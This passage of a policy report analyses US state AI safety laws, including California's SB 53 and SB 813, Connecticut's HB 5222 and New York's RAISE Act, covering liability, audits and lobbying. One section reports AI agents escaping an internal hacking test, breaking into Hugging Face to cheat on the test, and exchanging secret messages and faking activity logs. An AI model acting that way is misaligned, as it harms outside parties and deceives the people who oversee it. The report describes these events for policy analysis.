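On July 9, Wiener used the report to expand SB 53, until then a narrower bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, into what his office called a "landmark transparency measure" (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Legislators in 2025 therefore mostly debated how much developers must reveal, rather than how careful they must be, as in 2024. The change made the bill easier for Newsom to sign and for companies to accept, since several of them already published much of the required information.

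### What SB 53 gave up

SB 1047's duty of care and release ban failed with the veto, and Wiener did not restore them in SB 53. The July 2025 version of SB 53 still had other strict terms, but lawmakers removed them in the last weeks before passage.

| | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of reasonable care against catastrophe | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Yes | No | No |
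| Outside audits | Yes | From 2030 | No |
| Attorney general can change who is covered | No, a new board could | Yes | No |
| Contractors protected as whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of computing cost, then 30 percent | $10 million | $1 million |

The nonprofit newsroom San Francisco Public Press reported on the later amendments of August 29 and September 5, including a change to the rule on reporting stolen model weights. The July draft required developers to report a theft that could create safety risks, but the final law, like SB 315, requires a report only after death or injury. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, pointed out that anyone who fully controls a model can remove its safeguards by training it further. A report made only after a stolen model has hurt someone is too late to prevent that harm.

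The amendments also raised the revenue threshold for most duties from $100 million to $500 million, excused misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, and moved companies' assessments of their internal models from public reports to confidential summaries for the state's emergency office. A few changes made the bill stricter by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50 and requiring smaller frontier developers to publish basic information about their models.

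It is not clear who asked for each change. Wiener's spokesman said the discussions had involved the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He also said that Anthropic had given technical assistance and that Wiener had talked with TechNet, the trade association that later testified in Illinois. When the Public Press asked about individual edits, the senator's staff said they were "unable to answer these questions". At a hearing on September 11, Adam Billen of Encode, another sponsor, said the final amendments resulted from negotiations with the governor's administration and other stakeholders, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Newsom had already vetoed one bill, so his office could credibly threaten another veto in negotiations.

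At the same hearing, the committee's vice chair, Diane Dixon, asked why the large platforms had taken no position. Wiener said he couldn't speak for them. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association still opposed the bill unless he amended it further. In a joint letter, they complained that it targeted large developers and ignored small companies with dangerous models, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. The working group had made a similar point. But the trade groups' members include the large developers, and the amendment exempting more companies was among those adopted to address industry's concerns.

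Anthropic supported SB 53, writing that the bill's requirements would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other frontier companies already followed. It argued that without a law, companies might be tempted to cut back on safety and disclosure to compete. The Assembly passed the bill 57–7 on September 12, and the Senate gave final approval 29–8 the next day.

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large developer owes the lower fine, at most $1 million, for failing to publish a required document, misleading the public, failing to report an incident or breaking its own framework. If it did none of these and its model caused 50 deaths, it would owe the state no penalty under the act. The victims' families could sue it for negligence, and the $1 million limit would not apply to their damages. The Public Press misread the law when it treated the fine as a limit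 on liability and calculated that a company causing a mass-casualty event would pay at most $1 million, or $20,000 per life. The Assembly committee may have encouraged the confusion by writing that SB 53 caps "liability" at $1 million.

SB 53 does not change tort law. In the press release *What They Are Saying*, Wiener's office described the bill as imposing no new liability for harms caused by AI. Section 5 preserves existing rights and remedies in the same words that Illinois later used in SB 315. The duty of care survives only in the legislature's findings, which say that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. A plaintiff's lawyer could quote that finding in court, but it creates no obligation. The same year, Newsom signed AB 316, which, according to EPIC's *California tech legislation roundup*, stops businesses from defending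 themselves by arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

In 2025 the negotiators therefore gave up mostly verification and enforcement by the state. That still affects private suits, because an audit can uncover a skipped test that a victim would never have learned about, and a contract safety tester has less reason to come forward without legal protection. The final text protects the same limited group of employees as SB 315. Winshell (2025) criticized the narrower coverage in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

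*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by ARI, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, observes that without audits the state must depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to learn whether companies comply. It also quotes Newsom saying the bill "does a little, not enough".

### OpenAI's letter of August 2025

While the legislature was negotiating SB 53, OpenAI asked Newsom to accept other governments' rules in place of California's. In an August 11 letter titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, OpenAI's Chris Lehane proposed that the state treat a frontier developer as compliant once it had signed a parallel framework, such as the European Union's code of practice, or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI would have qualified immediately, because it had just announced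 that it would sign the European code and was already working with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Lehane's best argument was that a federal center can test models using classified information and national security specialists that a state doesn't have. Duplicate tests would waste money. However, SB 53 did not require the state to test anything. It required companies to publish their plans and report incidents, and California could easily receive and read those plans and reports.

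The blogger nomadsvagabonds distinguishes harmonization from substitution. With harmonization, California could use the same definitions and forms as Europe and still enforce its own law. Under Lehane's proposal, a company could have signed a commitment elsewhere instead of meeting its duties in California. The blogger also objects that the European code is voluntary, that it makes less information public than SB 53, and that federal evaluations may remain secret. These objections are sound, but the post is an unreliable record of what Lehane wrote. Its quotations don't match his letter, which never uses the term "safe harbor" or names SB 53.

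The letter mentioned liability only once, when it asked California not to drive smaller developers and start-ups away with "a liability regime", and it did not ask for a liability shield. SB 53 did not change negligence law, so treating OpenAI as compliant with the bill would have spared the company paperwork and penalties but would not have stopped injured people from suing.

The same mechanism appeared in SB 3444 six months later, but there a developer "deemed" to have complied gained protection from lawsuits.

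| | OpenAI's letter | SB 53 as enacted | SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted substitute | European code or federal agreement | Federal standards the state designates as equivalent or stricter | European code, federal agreement or a similar state framework |
| What the developer does | Signs | Declares its choice and meets the standards | Agrees to the code, signs the agreement or follows the other state's framework |
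| What it gains | Counts as compliant with state requirements | Counts as compliant with incident-reporting rules | Liability shield |
| Victims' negligence claims | Unchanged | Unchanged | Barred for critical harms |

The resemblance makes it more likely that OpenAI influenced the wording of SB 3444, which the bill's sponsor called the company's initiative, but it doesn't prove who drafted the clause. It also somewhat supports Caitlin Niedermeyer's later explanation that OpenAI had backed the Illinois bill for coordination, since the company had asked for the same coordination in California without a liability shield. But because of that earlier request, OpenAI should have noticed that the Illinois bill added a shield.

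California gave OpenAI only a small part of what the company wanted. As the table shows, the clause in SB 53 accepts only federal standards, and only for incident reporting. Signing an agreement earns a developer no credit under the clause, and a developer that chooses a federal standard and then fails to meet it violates the California act.

Later reports said that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* points out that the letter documents no formal opposition to that bill. Still, if Newsom had accepted the proposal, most of SB 53 would not have applied to OpenAI. According to DeepLearning.AI's account of four California transparency laws, Lehane also publicly criticized California's approach around the time the bill became law, arguing that America leads best with nationwide rules.

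### After the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an internal test of their hacking skills and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The models had found an unknown flaw in a server, used it to reach the internet, and stolen information that would help them cheat on the test. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed incidents of their own. None of the three companies' incidents triggered SB 53's reporting rule.

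At an Assembly hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold". SB 53 and SB 315 define an incident the same way. Since nobody had died or been injured, only the category for models that deceive their developers might have applied.

Later in August, investigators from the research group METR reported that OpenAI's agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, so the exception for tests of deception arguably did not apply. The company could still argue that the episode did not materially raise the risk of a disaster on the scale the law describes. Under SB 53, the developer makes that judgment first, so the state may never hear about an incident the developer decides not to report.

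Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He is probably right about reporting, because the bill would have required a report within 72 hours when a model's autonomous behavior demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if it hurt no one. Penalties are less certain, since the attorney general would have had to prove both a violation and either harm or an imminent threat. Audits might have found weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment beforehand, although an annual audit can easily miss a flaw the company doesn't know about.

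On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Its global affairs team wrote on LinkedIn that the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin 2026) describes two proposals. Developers would have to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. They would also have to protect, at every stage of development, against models that evade internal security controls. Constantin calls OpenAI the first major AI lab to seek changes to the law.

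The proposals would have closed a gap in SB 53. The law already requires a large developer to describe how it manages the risks of models it uses internally, including models that circumvent oversight, but the developer chooses what to promise. A direct duty to monitor would let the attorney general act even against a company that had promised little. But OpenAI defined the conduct so narrowly that the definition covers little beyond the Hugging Face attack. The proposals would not have restored compulsory audits or the larger fines, and they did not address what a developer owes the victims of a break-in.

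OpenAI also had self-interested reasons to make the request. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had announced an investigation, and rivals would have had to follow the same rules. Even so, the request differed considerably from the company's letter of the previous August, in which it had wanted California to accept its commitments elsewhere as sufficient.

It came too late for the regular legislative session, which ended on August 31, ten days after the post. In September, OpenAI backed four other California bills, including proposals on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors (Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*). Newsom signed two bills on those subjects that month, SB 813 and AB 1405, which create a framework for independent audits and a state registry of auditors (CBS News' *California adopts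 new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). The new laws partly revive an idea that legislators had cut from SB 53.

In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, still listed incident reporting among the things California needed to improve. Its authors include Cuéllar, who helped lead Newsom's working group and has since joined Anthropic. The same month, California sued OpenAI over the break-in.

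## California SB 813 and Connecticut HB 5222: certification in exchange for legal protection

SB 813, one of the two audit bills that Newsom signed in September 2026, originally offered AI companies protection from lawsuits. Under its March 2025 text, a company could have defeated most claims for injury or property damage if a state-approved private body had certified the AI model involved. Legislators cut back that protection within five weeks and dropped it by January 2026. Connecticut's HB 5222, which passed in May 2026, lets certified companies tell a jury about the certificate, which is much less than SB 813 first offered.

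### How certification would have worked

The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat from Pleasanton, called the certifiers "multistakeholder regulatory organizations". Later versions and the Connecticut law call them independent verification organizations, or IVOs. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), a staff analysis of the March text, describes a five-step process.

1. A private body sends the state attorney general a plan for auditing AI developers. The plan has to cover dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and stolen models.
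2. The attorney general reviews the body's staff, methods and independence from the industry, and licenses it for three years if its plan would keep risks acceptable.
3. A developer volunteers a model or application. The certifier checks whether the developer took "heightened care" and followed best practices.
4. If the model passes, the certifier issues a certificate, which it must withdraw if the model later falls short.
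5. Someone is injured and sues. The developer produces the certificate in court.

The bill set no technical standards and would have left each certifier to propose its own. The attorney general could have accepted or rejected a certifier's plan but not changed it. The state would have had to license at least one certifier, even if every application was poor.

### What the certificate was worth

Under the March 2025 version of SB 813, a certificate was an affirmative defense if it was in force when the plaintiff was harmed. The committee's summary calls this "civil immunity", which is technically wrong but close to the practical effect. The defense covered all claims for personal injury or property damage caused by a certified model or application, including product liability claims. It protected developers, deployers and users, with an exception only for intentional misconduct.

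SB 813 offered broader protection in several ways than Illinois SB 3444. The Illinois bill covered only catastrophes and excluded reckless developers, whereas SB 813 would have protected a reckless company from a suit over a single death. But SB 813 required an outsider to examine the model first, while a developer could qualify under the Illinois bill by publishing its own documents and following them.

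Committee staff gave the example of a company that buys a certified system for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway. If a car kills a pedestrian, the family can sue neither the company nor the developer. The timing rule could also produce odd results. A developer that released a model carelessly and got it certified a month later would be protected from lawsuits over any injuries after that, while a careful developer whose certificate lapsed the day before an accident would not be protected.

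At the committee's hearing on April 29, McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken due care. Deployers and users lost their protection. A plaintiff could rebut the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it.

That change removed nearly all of the certificate's legal force. A plaintiff in a negligence suit already has to produce evidence of carelessness, which would normally have been enough to rebut the presumption. Product liability claims that don't depend on the developer's care would have gone ahead regardless. The certificate might still have impressed a jury. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813* (2025) still described the bill as a shield against liability, which was no longer accurate.

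According to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), the appropriations committee then put the bill on the suspense file, a list of bills with possible costs to the state that the committee decides on in a batch. The committee held the bill there on May 23, which stopped it from advancing. The recorded concerns were unknown costs to the Department of Justice and the courts. Nobody has explained publicly whether the dispute over liability also mattered.

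McNerney revived the bill on January 5, 2026, without the presumption, as the official summaries of each version in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. A senator could easily have missed the change, because the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) repeated the old warning about what the presumption would cost the courts. The Senate passed the bill 31–7 that month.

A July amendment, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), made the bill address lawsuits again. It made an audit under the bill's standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a suit over harm caused by AI. The final law, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), keeps that clause but drops most of the bill's other mechanisms. A state agency must set up a process for approving verifiers by January 2028, but no company has to hire one, and the law no longer provides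 for certificates.

| Text | Effect in court | Who benefits | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, March 2025 | Affirmative defense to injury and property claims | Any defendant | Intentional misconduct |
| SB 813, May 2025 | Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care | Developers | Contrary evidence |
| SB 813, January 2026 | None | Nobody | |
| SB 813 as enacted | An audit is relevant but not conclusive | Either side | |
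| HB 5222 | Verification is admissible in private injury and property suits | Verified companies | Recklessness, misleading the verifier, ignoring required fixes |

In the earlier example of the woman who falls ill after a chatbot helps a man poison her town's water, a certificate would have ended her case against the developer under the March text, even if the developer had skipped an obvious test. Under the May text, she could have introduced evidence of the skipped test and continued her case. Under the law as enacted, the developer can tell the jury about its audit, and she can reply that the auditor never looked at chemical weapons. She could also use the audit as evidence if its findings were bad for the developer.

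### The case for trading claims for certificates

The policy writer Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, set out the theory in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Private bodies, authorized and supervised by government, would certify frontier developers that opted in. In return, those developers would be protected from tort liability when customers misused their models. The protection he proposed was narrower than SB 813's, which also covered accidents. It would still have defeated the poisoned woman's claim, since the poisoner was a customer.

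Ball objects to relying on courts because they are slow and unpredictable. A court decides what a developer should have done only after someone has been hurt, often years later, when the model is obsolete, and a jury in another state may decide differently. A certifier, unlike a judge, could tell a developer in advance which tests are enough.

Legislation can also be too slow, because a statute that names particular tests may be out of date before it takes effect. Specialists can revise a standard without waiting for a new bill. This is the main argument of Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813 and promoted the Connecticut pilot. Fathom compares certifiers to the private board that writes American accounting standards and to LEED, the rating system for green buildings. Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who supports the Connecticut law, says in Fathom's press release that government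 sets the safety outcomes and licensed experts verify whether companies meet them.

These arguments support certification better than they support the legal protection. A builder can't use LEED certification as a defense if a wall collapses and injures someone. Senate Judiciary staff thought the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough reward for getting certified. Fathom would presumably reply that few developers will pay for a demanding voluntary audit unless they get a concrete benefit in return. The Connecticut pilot may produce some evidence on this, since the state's evaluation can cover how many companies take part.

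### Lenient certifiers, captured certifiers and lost claims

Certifiers that compete for customers have a reason to be lenient, and a developer could choose the one with the weakest requirements. Senate Judiciary Committee staff called this a race to the bottom. Supporters could answer that the state controls who may enter the market. The attorney general could revoke a certifier's license if a model it had approved caused significant harm, so a lenient certifier would risk its whole business. Under the April amendments, the attorney general would also set minimum requirements for certifiers' plans.

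The threat of revocation should work reasonably well against frequent accidents, but it is weak against rare disasters. A certifier that approves a model with a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe during the three-year license has a 99 percent chance of keeping that license. Minimum requirements are a better safeguard if the state has people who can write them, but several groups doubted that the attorney general's office did.

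Capture is a separate concern, because even a monopoly certifier might come to share the industry's views. The March text would have had applicants audit their own independence and report the results, and it set no specific limit on industry funding. Fathom told the committee that only a handful of organizations were qualified to be certifiers and that it was one of them. Having few certifiers limits developers' ability to shop around, but it also makes a bad certifier harder to remove, because many developers would depend on its certificates.

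The amendments addressed part of this criticism by requiring rules on conflicts of interest and disclosure of donors and fees. The enacted law lets a verifier charge the company it assesses at market rates, but not on terms that depend on the result. Financial auditors work under similar rules and still have an incentive to please clients who could rehire them. The industry group TechNet had the opposite concern, fearing that certifiers would shut out companies' expertise and produce overly academic standards.

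Only the objection about victims changed the bill. The Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent injured people, pointed out that a company can already argue in court that it met good industry standards, which would include a certifier's standards if they were sound. The affirmative defense would therefore have made the most difference where the certifier's standards were poor or the certifier had made a mistake.

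Supporters could reasonably reply that juries make mistakes too, and that after a tragedy they may find a careful developer negligent because the danger looks obvious in hindsight. They could also point out that certification required "heightened care", which sounds stricter than the reasonable care of negligence law and might have prevented some injuries. The disagreement depends partly on whether certifiers or juries would err more often, and no certifier had yet assessed a model under such a law. But the March text resolved every doubt against the victim, even in cases of recklessness, and the risk of hindsight bias doesn't justify that. It also gave deployers a reason not to investigate a certified product, because what they didn't know couldn't be used to show intent.

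### What Connecticut enacted

Connecticut's pilot is section 47 of a consumer protection bill that also covers baby food, event tickets and mold removal. The legislature first passed a similar pilot in SB 5, a broad AI bill, then replaced it with this one, which became law as part of Public Act 26-100. The details below come from the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning the Department of Consumer Protection's Recommendations Regarding Various Statutes* (2026).

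From October 2027 to March 2031, the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers. Each applicant must name the harms it wants to prevent, define an acceptable level of risk for each, and propose numerical targets for measuring it. Companies decide whether to have a model verified. The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, 15 months after it opens, so there may be few verified models to study and probably no finished lawsuits.

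Verification gives a company a small advantage in court. The company may introduce it as evidence when a private plaintiff sues over personal injury or property damage, if the harm falls within the scope the state approved for that verifier. Verification against cyber risks, for example, does not help a company sued over a poisoning. The company also loses the benefit if it acted recklessly or worse, materially misled the verifier or failed to make a required correction. The attorney general and state agencies can ignore the verification when they enforce the law.

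Fathom describes this benefit as "evidentiary support in the event of litigation" and a meaningful incentive to take part, which seems to overstate its value. Even without the statute, a developer could often present evidence that it had followed good industry practice. The statute mainly spares it an argument over whether a verifier's certificate is hearsay, and the jury may give the certificate no weight. The law could leave verified companies slightly worse off in some cases, because it makes the evidence admissible only in injury and property suits. A company sued over a purely financial loss might otherwise have been able to use it.

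The exception for recklessness will be awkward to apply because the judge may have to decide whether the company was reckless, which is the issue in dispute, before the jury can hear about the certificate.

An April version of SB 5 proposed stronger legal protection, though for businesses that use AI rather than for developers as such. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research (2026), a business that followed an approved program's guidelines would have counted as complying with the state's privacy and unfair-trade laws. Because individuals can sue under the unfair-trade law, this safe harbor might have blocked some private claims as well as state enforcement.

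Other states have moved more cautiously. In April 2026, Virginia's governor, Abigail Spanberger, signed a law requiring a state commission to study independent verification. Ohio legislators proposed a verification scheme in HB 628, which TechNet cited as part of a growing patchwork. A draft bill in Congress would also license IVOs, but their audits of large frontier developers would be compulsory.

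### Who backed the bills, and who noticed

Frontier developers do not appear to have been behind SB 813. None is on the lists of supporters and opponents from April 2025, January 2026 or July 2026. Fathom says that philanthropists fund it and that it takes no corporate donations, including from frontier labs. That rules out direct company money, but it does not identify the donors or rule out donations from individuals who became rich from technology. In 2025 the only registered supporters besides Fathom were 21 individuals, including academics.

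The industry trade groups TechNet, the Chamber of Progress and the California Chamber of Commerce also opposed the 2025 bill despite its liability protection, mostly because its terms were vague and it created new institutions. They may have feared that companies would come to be expected to hold the voluntary certificate, and that juries would ask why a company didn't have it. By January 2026, with the presumption gone, TechNet was complaining that the framework "lacks clear incentives".

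Dropping the legal protection did more to reduce opposition from consumer and technology-policy groups. The Consumer Attorneys, the Children's Advocacy Institute and two other such groups had opposed the bill in 2025, but none of them is on the July 2026 list of opponents. Encode and the Secure AI Project, which had sponsored SB 53, now offered to support the bill if McNerney amended it. Business groups continued to oppose it, and in August the software trade group BSA warned that California might diverge from international standards. The Assembly passed the bill 67–6.

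OpenAI backed a California proposal on independent safety assessments in September 2026, about eight months after the presumption was dropped. Anthropic wanted something stronger than either state's law. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models and for power to block unsafe releases in a June 2026 essay quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

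Press attention was light and came mostly from specialists. The law firm Pillsbury described a "certification shield" in a client note. The libertarian Reason Foundation, in *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, urged caution about who would do the certifying. Pluribus News' *Conn. set to launch first state AI safety testing program* led with the Connecticut pilot, but Transformer gave HB 5222 one line in its weekly newsletter, and Bloomberg Government's *Connecticut's Lamont Signs AI Law With Employer Notice Mandate* (2026) led with SB 5's rules for employers. California's bill passed that August, three months after Connecticut had authorized its pilot. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* reported that the California bill's backers called it the first state framework of its kind.

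The California shield drew far less outcry than SB 3444, although it would have protected reckless companies and covered much smaller harms. Committee staff and organized opponents identified the problem at the bill's first hearing on the subject, and McNerney agreed to drop the shield the same day.

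## New York's RAISE Act and campaign money in AI policy

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, never contained a liability shield. As with California's SB 53, legislators and companies fought over duties and fines. The legislature passed a demanding version in June 2025. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, insisted on replacing most of it with California's language before she would sign. That same week, the super PAC Leading the Future released its first advertisement against the bill's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, who was running for Congress. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. By November 2026, Leading the Future and its main rival had spent well over $100 million.

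### What the legislature passed

The bill was strictest when Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced it in March 2025. That version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), would have required every large developer to hire an outside auditor each year and protected employees and contractors who reported dangers. The maximum fine would have been 5 percent of what the developer had spent on computing to train its frontier models, or 15 percent for a repeat violation. The bill would also have barred companies from using their terms of service to shift liability for a violation onto customers.

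By June 9, the bill no longer contained any of these provisions. According to the tracking site PolicyRisk, both chambers passed it on June 12. Transformer attributes the removal of the audit rule, which Illinois later adopted, to industry opposition. That opposition must have influenced the legislature, because Hochul never received a bill with the audit rule.

The version they passed, which the New York State Senate printed on June 9, applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. A developer had to write a safety protocol with protections that would "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm", publish it with redactions, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It also had to safeguard against unreasonable risk and could not release a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". California's SB 1047 and Illinois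 SB 3261 contained similar bans, and neither became law.

The RAISE Act defined "critical harm" almost the same way as Illinois SB 3444, whose drafters probably borrowed the definition. The RAISE Act required developers to prevent these harms, whereas SB 3444 would shield developers from liability for them.

The June bill set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The March percentages would have allowed larger fines for any developer that had spent more than $200 million on training. A company that had spent $1 billion could have been fined up to $50 million for a first violation.

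### What it said about lawsuits

The March text let employees seek a court order if a developer silenced or punished them for reporting dangers, but it did not specify whether anyone else could sue over a violation. The June text dropped the employee provision. Like Illinois SB 315 a year later, it denied a private right of action but preserved all "rights or remedies under existing law", so the families of the 150 pathogen victims could still have sued for negligence.

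The bill would have given plaintiffs practical help by requiring developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep the records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. A plaintiff's lawyer who obtained those records could have asked an expert to rerun the tests and judge whether they were adequate.

The legislature also narrowed the act's treatment of crimes committed with a model. Under the March version, harm caused by a criminal counted against the developer if the developer's activities had made it substantially easier or more likely. Under the June version, the developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, and the crime had to be both reasonably foreseeable as a *probable* consequence and preventable through better design or security. A developer whose chatbot helped a man poison a town's water could have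 argued that the poisoning was possible but not probable. That argument might have defeated the state's case for a penalty, but the test was part of the act's definitions and would not have applied to a victim's negligence suit.

### Hochul's rewrite

New York's governor can send legislators a marked-up bill, known as a redline, and negotiate changes before deciding whether to sign. Hochul sent hers on December 9, 2025, ten days before the deadline for an agreement. Two people who had read it told Lapowsky, in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, that it replaced the whole bill with the text of California's SB 53, with minimal changes. One of them complained that a law "always meant to be a floor" would become the ceiling. California already required the same disclosures from large developers, so New York would have gained little except the power to punish violations itself.

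Hochul objected in her signing memo that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). This is a fair criticism of phrases such as "appropriate safeguards" and "unreasonable risk", which the bill did not define. It does not explain why she wanted to cut the fines, which were already specific, or to exempt developers with little revenue.

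Legislators won some concessions in the negotiations. According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), they restored the 72-hour deadline, which starts when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. They also won a requirement that safety plans describe "in detail" how a developer handles risks, and a new state office to oversee the law. They failed to keep the release ban or the threshold based on computing cost.

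| | First version, March 2025 | As passed, June 2025 | Hochul's proposal, December 2025 | Final law, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum fine, first violation | 5 percent of computing cost | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine, later violations | 15 percent of computing cost | $30 million | $1 million | $3 million |
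| Main duties apply to | Developers with high computing costs | Developers with high computing costs | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |

Hochul signed the June bill on December 19 with the understanding that the legislature would replace it. The Senate passed the replacement 58–1 in January 2026, and she signed it on March 27. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

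The final text, published by the New York State Senate, again denies a private right of action and preserves existing claims. It drops the duty to keep test records detailed enough for the tests to be repeated, so plaintiffs will have to rely more on what developers chose to write down. Developers must report the theft of a model only if it results in death or injury. California's law has the same weakness, which Gounardes had deliberately kept out of his own bill. He told the San Francisco Public Press that Hochul's office would not accept his view.

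Most of what developers must do today is nearly the same under the two states' laws, but New York's new office can also make rules. It may consider requiring further reports, including information about what happened after an incident, so New York's law could become stricter without another vote. The Public Press overlooks this power when it considers the laws nearly indistinguishable in effect. Bores argued that the deal had "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling", which was true of the reporting deadline and the new office but not of the provisions he had lost.

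### Who pressed the governor

The trade groups NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress asked Hochul to veto the bill. The American Innovators Network, the start-up coalition backed by Andreessen Horowitz that later fought audits in Illinois, ran the best-documented campaign. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* found state records of lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 for 2025. One contract promised "hyperlocal activation services", which included recruiting people to "champion responsible AI".

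The network also spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising between June and early October. Almost $60,000 of that paid for Google ads about the RAISE Act, and these ads appeared more than six million times. Some of its Facebook ads gave readers a form letter to send to the governor. According to *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, a group of technology companies and universities ran a smaller campaign that cost at most $25,000.

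Both sides also raised money for Hochul's own reelection campaign. Dayen reported in The American Prospect that the venture capitalist Ron Conway, an opponent of the bill and a backer of Leading the Future, and the trade group Tech:NYC held fundraisers for her. Bores and other supporters of the bill had also held one, which raised about $250,000. Dayen's sources suspected that she delayed acting on the bill for months to collect donations from both sides. Her spokesperson told Lapowsky that donations have "no impact on government decisions".

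The case that industry pressure shaped the rewrite is fairly strong. Tech:NYC had said it wanted the bill to look more like California's law, and Hochul proposed that change. But Lapowsky's sources said her redline went further than Tech:NYC had asked, and that the group preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording. Hochul may have had her own reasons for wanting the two states' laws to match, since developers release the same model in both states and the federal government was threatening to override state AI laws.

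One of Lapowsky's sources had a simpler theory, a "gut reaction" that the super PAC had frightened the governor. The advertisement against Bores cannot be the main explanation, because CNN reported it on December 10, a day after Hochul had sent legislators a complete replacement text that must have taken time to prepare. The threat of such spending could still have influenced her, since Leading the Future's plan to defeat Bores had been public since November.

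### What the lobbying registers show

Figures for the frontier developers' own state lobbying are scarce. In New York, Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025) used the state register to show that several large technology companies had increased their spending on AI policy since 2023. Anthropic first registered there in July 2025, a month after the legislature passed the RAISE Act and while the bill awaited the governor's decision. Alphabet and Meta concentrated their spending on bills like the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025).

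In California, lobbying records show that Anthropic spent $200,000, which the San Francisco Public Press describes as money spent to influence SB 53. Illinois records include even less about spending. OpenAI and Anthropic both hired lobbyists in Springfield in 2026, but lobbyists there have traditionally had to disclose what they spend on officials, such as meals, and not what their clients pay them. The Illinois register can therefore confirm that OpenAI had lobbyists while SB 3444 was pending, but not how much the company paid them.

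These sums are small for state politics. Spending on lobbying New York's state and local governments totaled $384.8 million in 2025, according to City & State's *NY lobbyists raked in a record $384.8 million last year* (2026). The American Innovators Network's contracts make up less than 0.1 percent of that.

Press reports more often quote federal lobbying figures, which companies file with Congress. Those figures cover lobbying of Congress and federal agencies on everything from chip exports to defense contracts. They should be counted separately from state lobbying, because a company could spend millions in Washington without spending anything in Illinois.

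Even an exact state total would reveal little about lobbying on a particular bill, because a company that lobbies on ten bills usually reports one sum, without dividing it among them or saying which amendments it sought. Anthropic's $200,000 could have paid for praising SB 53, for trying to weaken it, or partly for other work. The totals also leave out fundraisers, advertising, and lobbying by trade groups on their members' behalf. A large total doesn't prove influence, since companies may spend most on the bills they are losing. OpenAI may have spent almost nothing on its most important act in Illinois, which was asking a senator to file SB 3444.

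### The campaign against Bores

Leading the Future began in August 2025 with pledges of more than $100 million. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the AI company Perplexity and the investor Joe Lonsdale. It wanted one national set of AI rules in place of differing state laws. It worked through a Democratic committee, Think Big, and a Republican one, American Mission.

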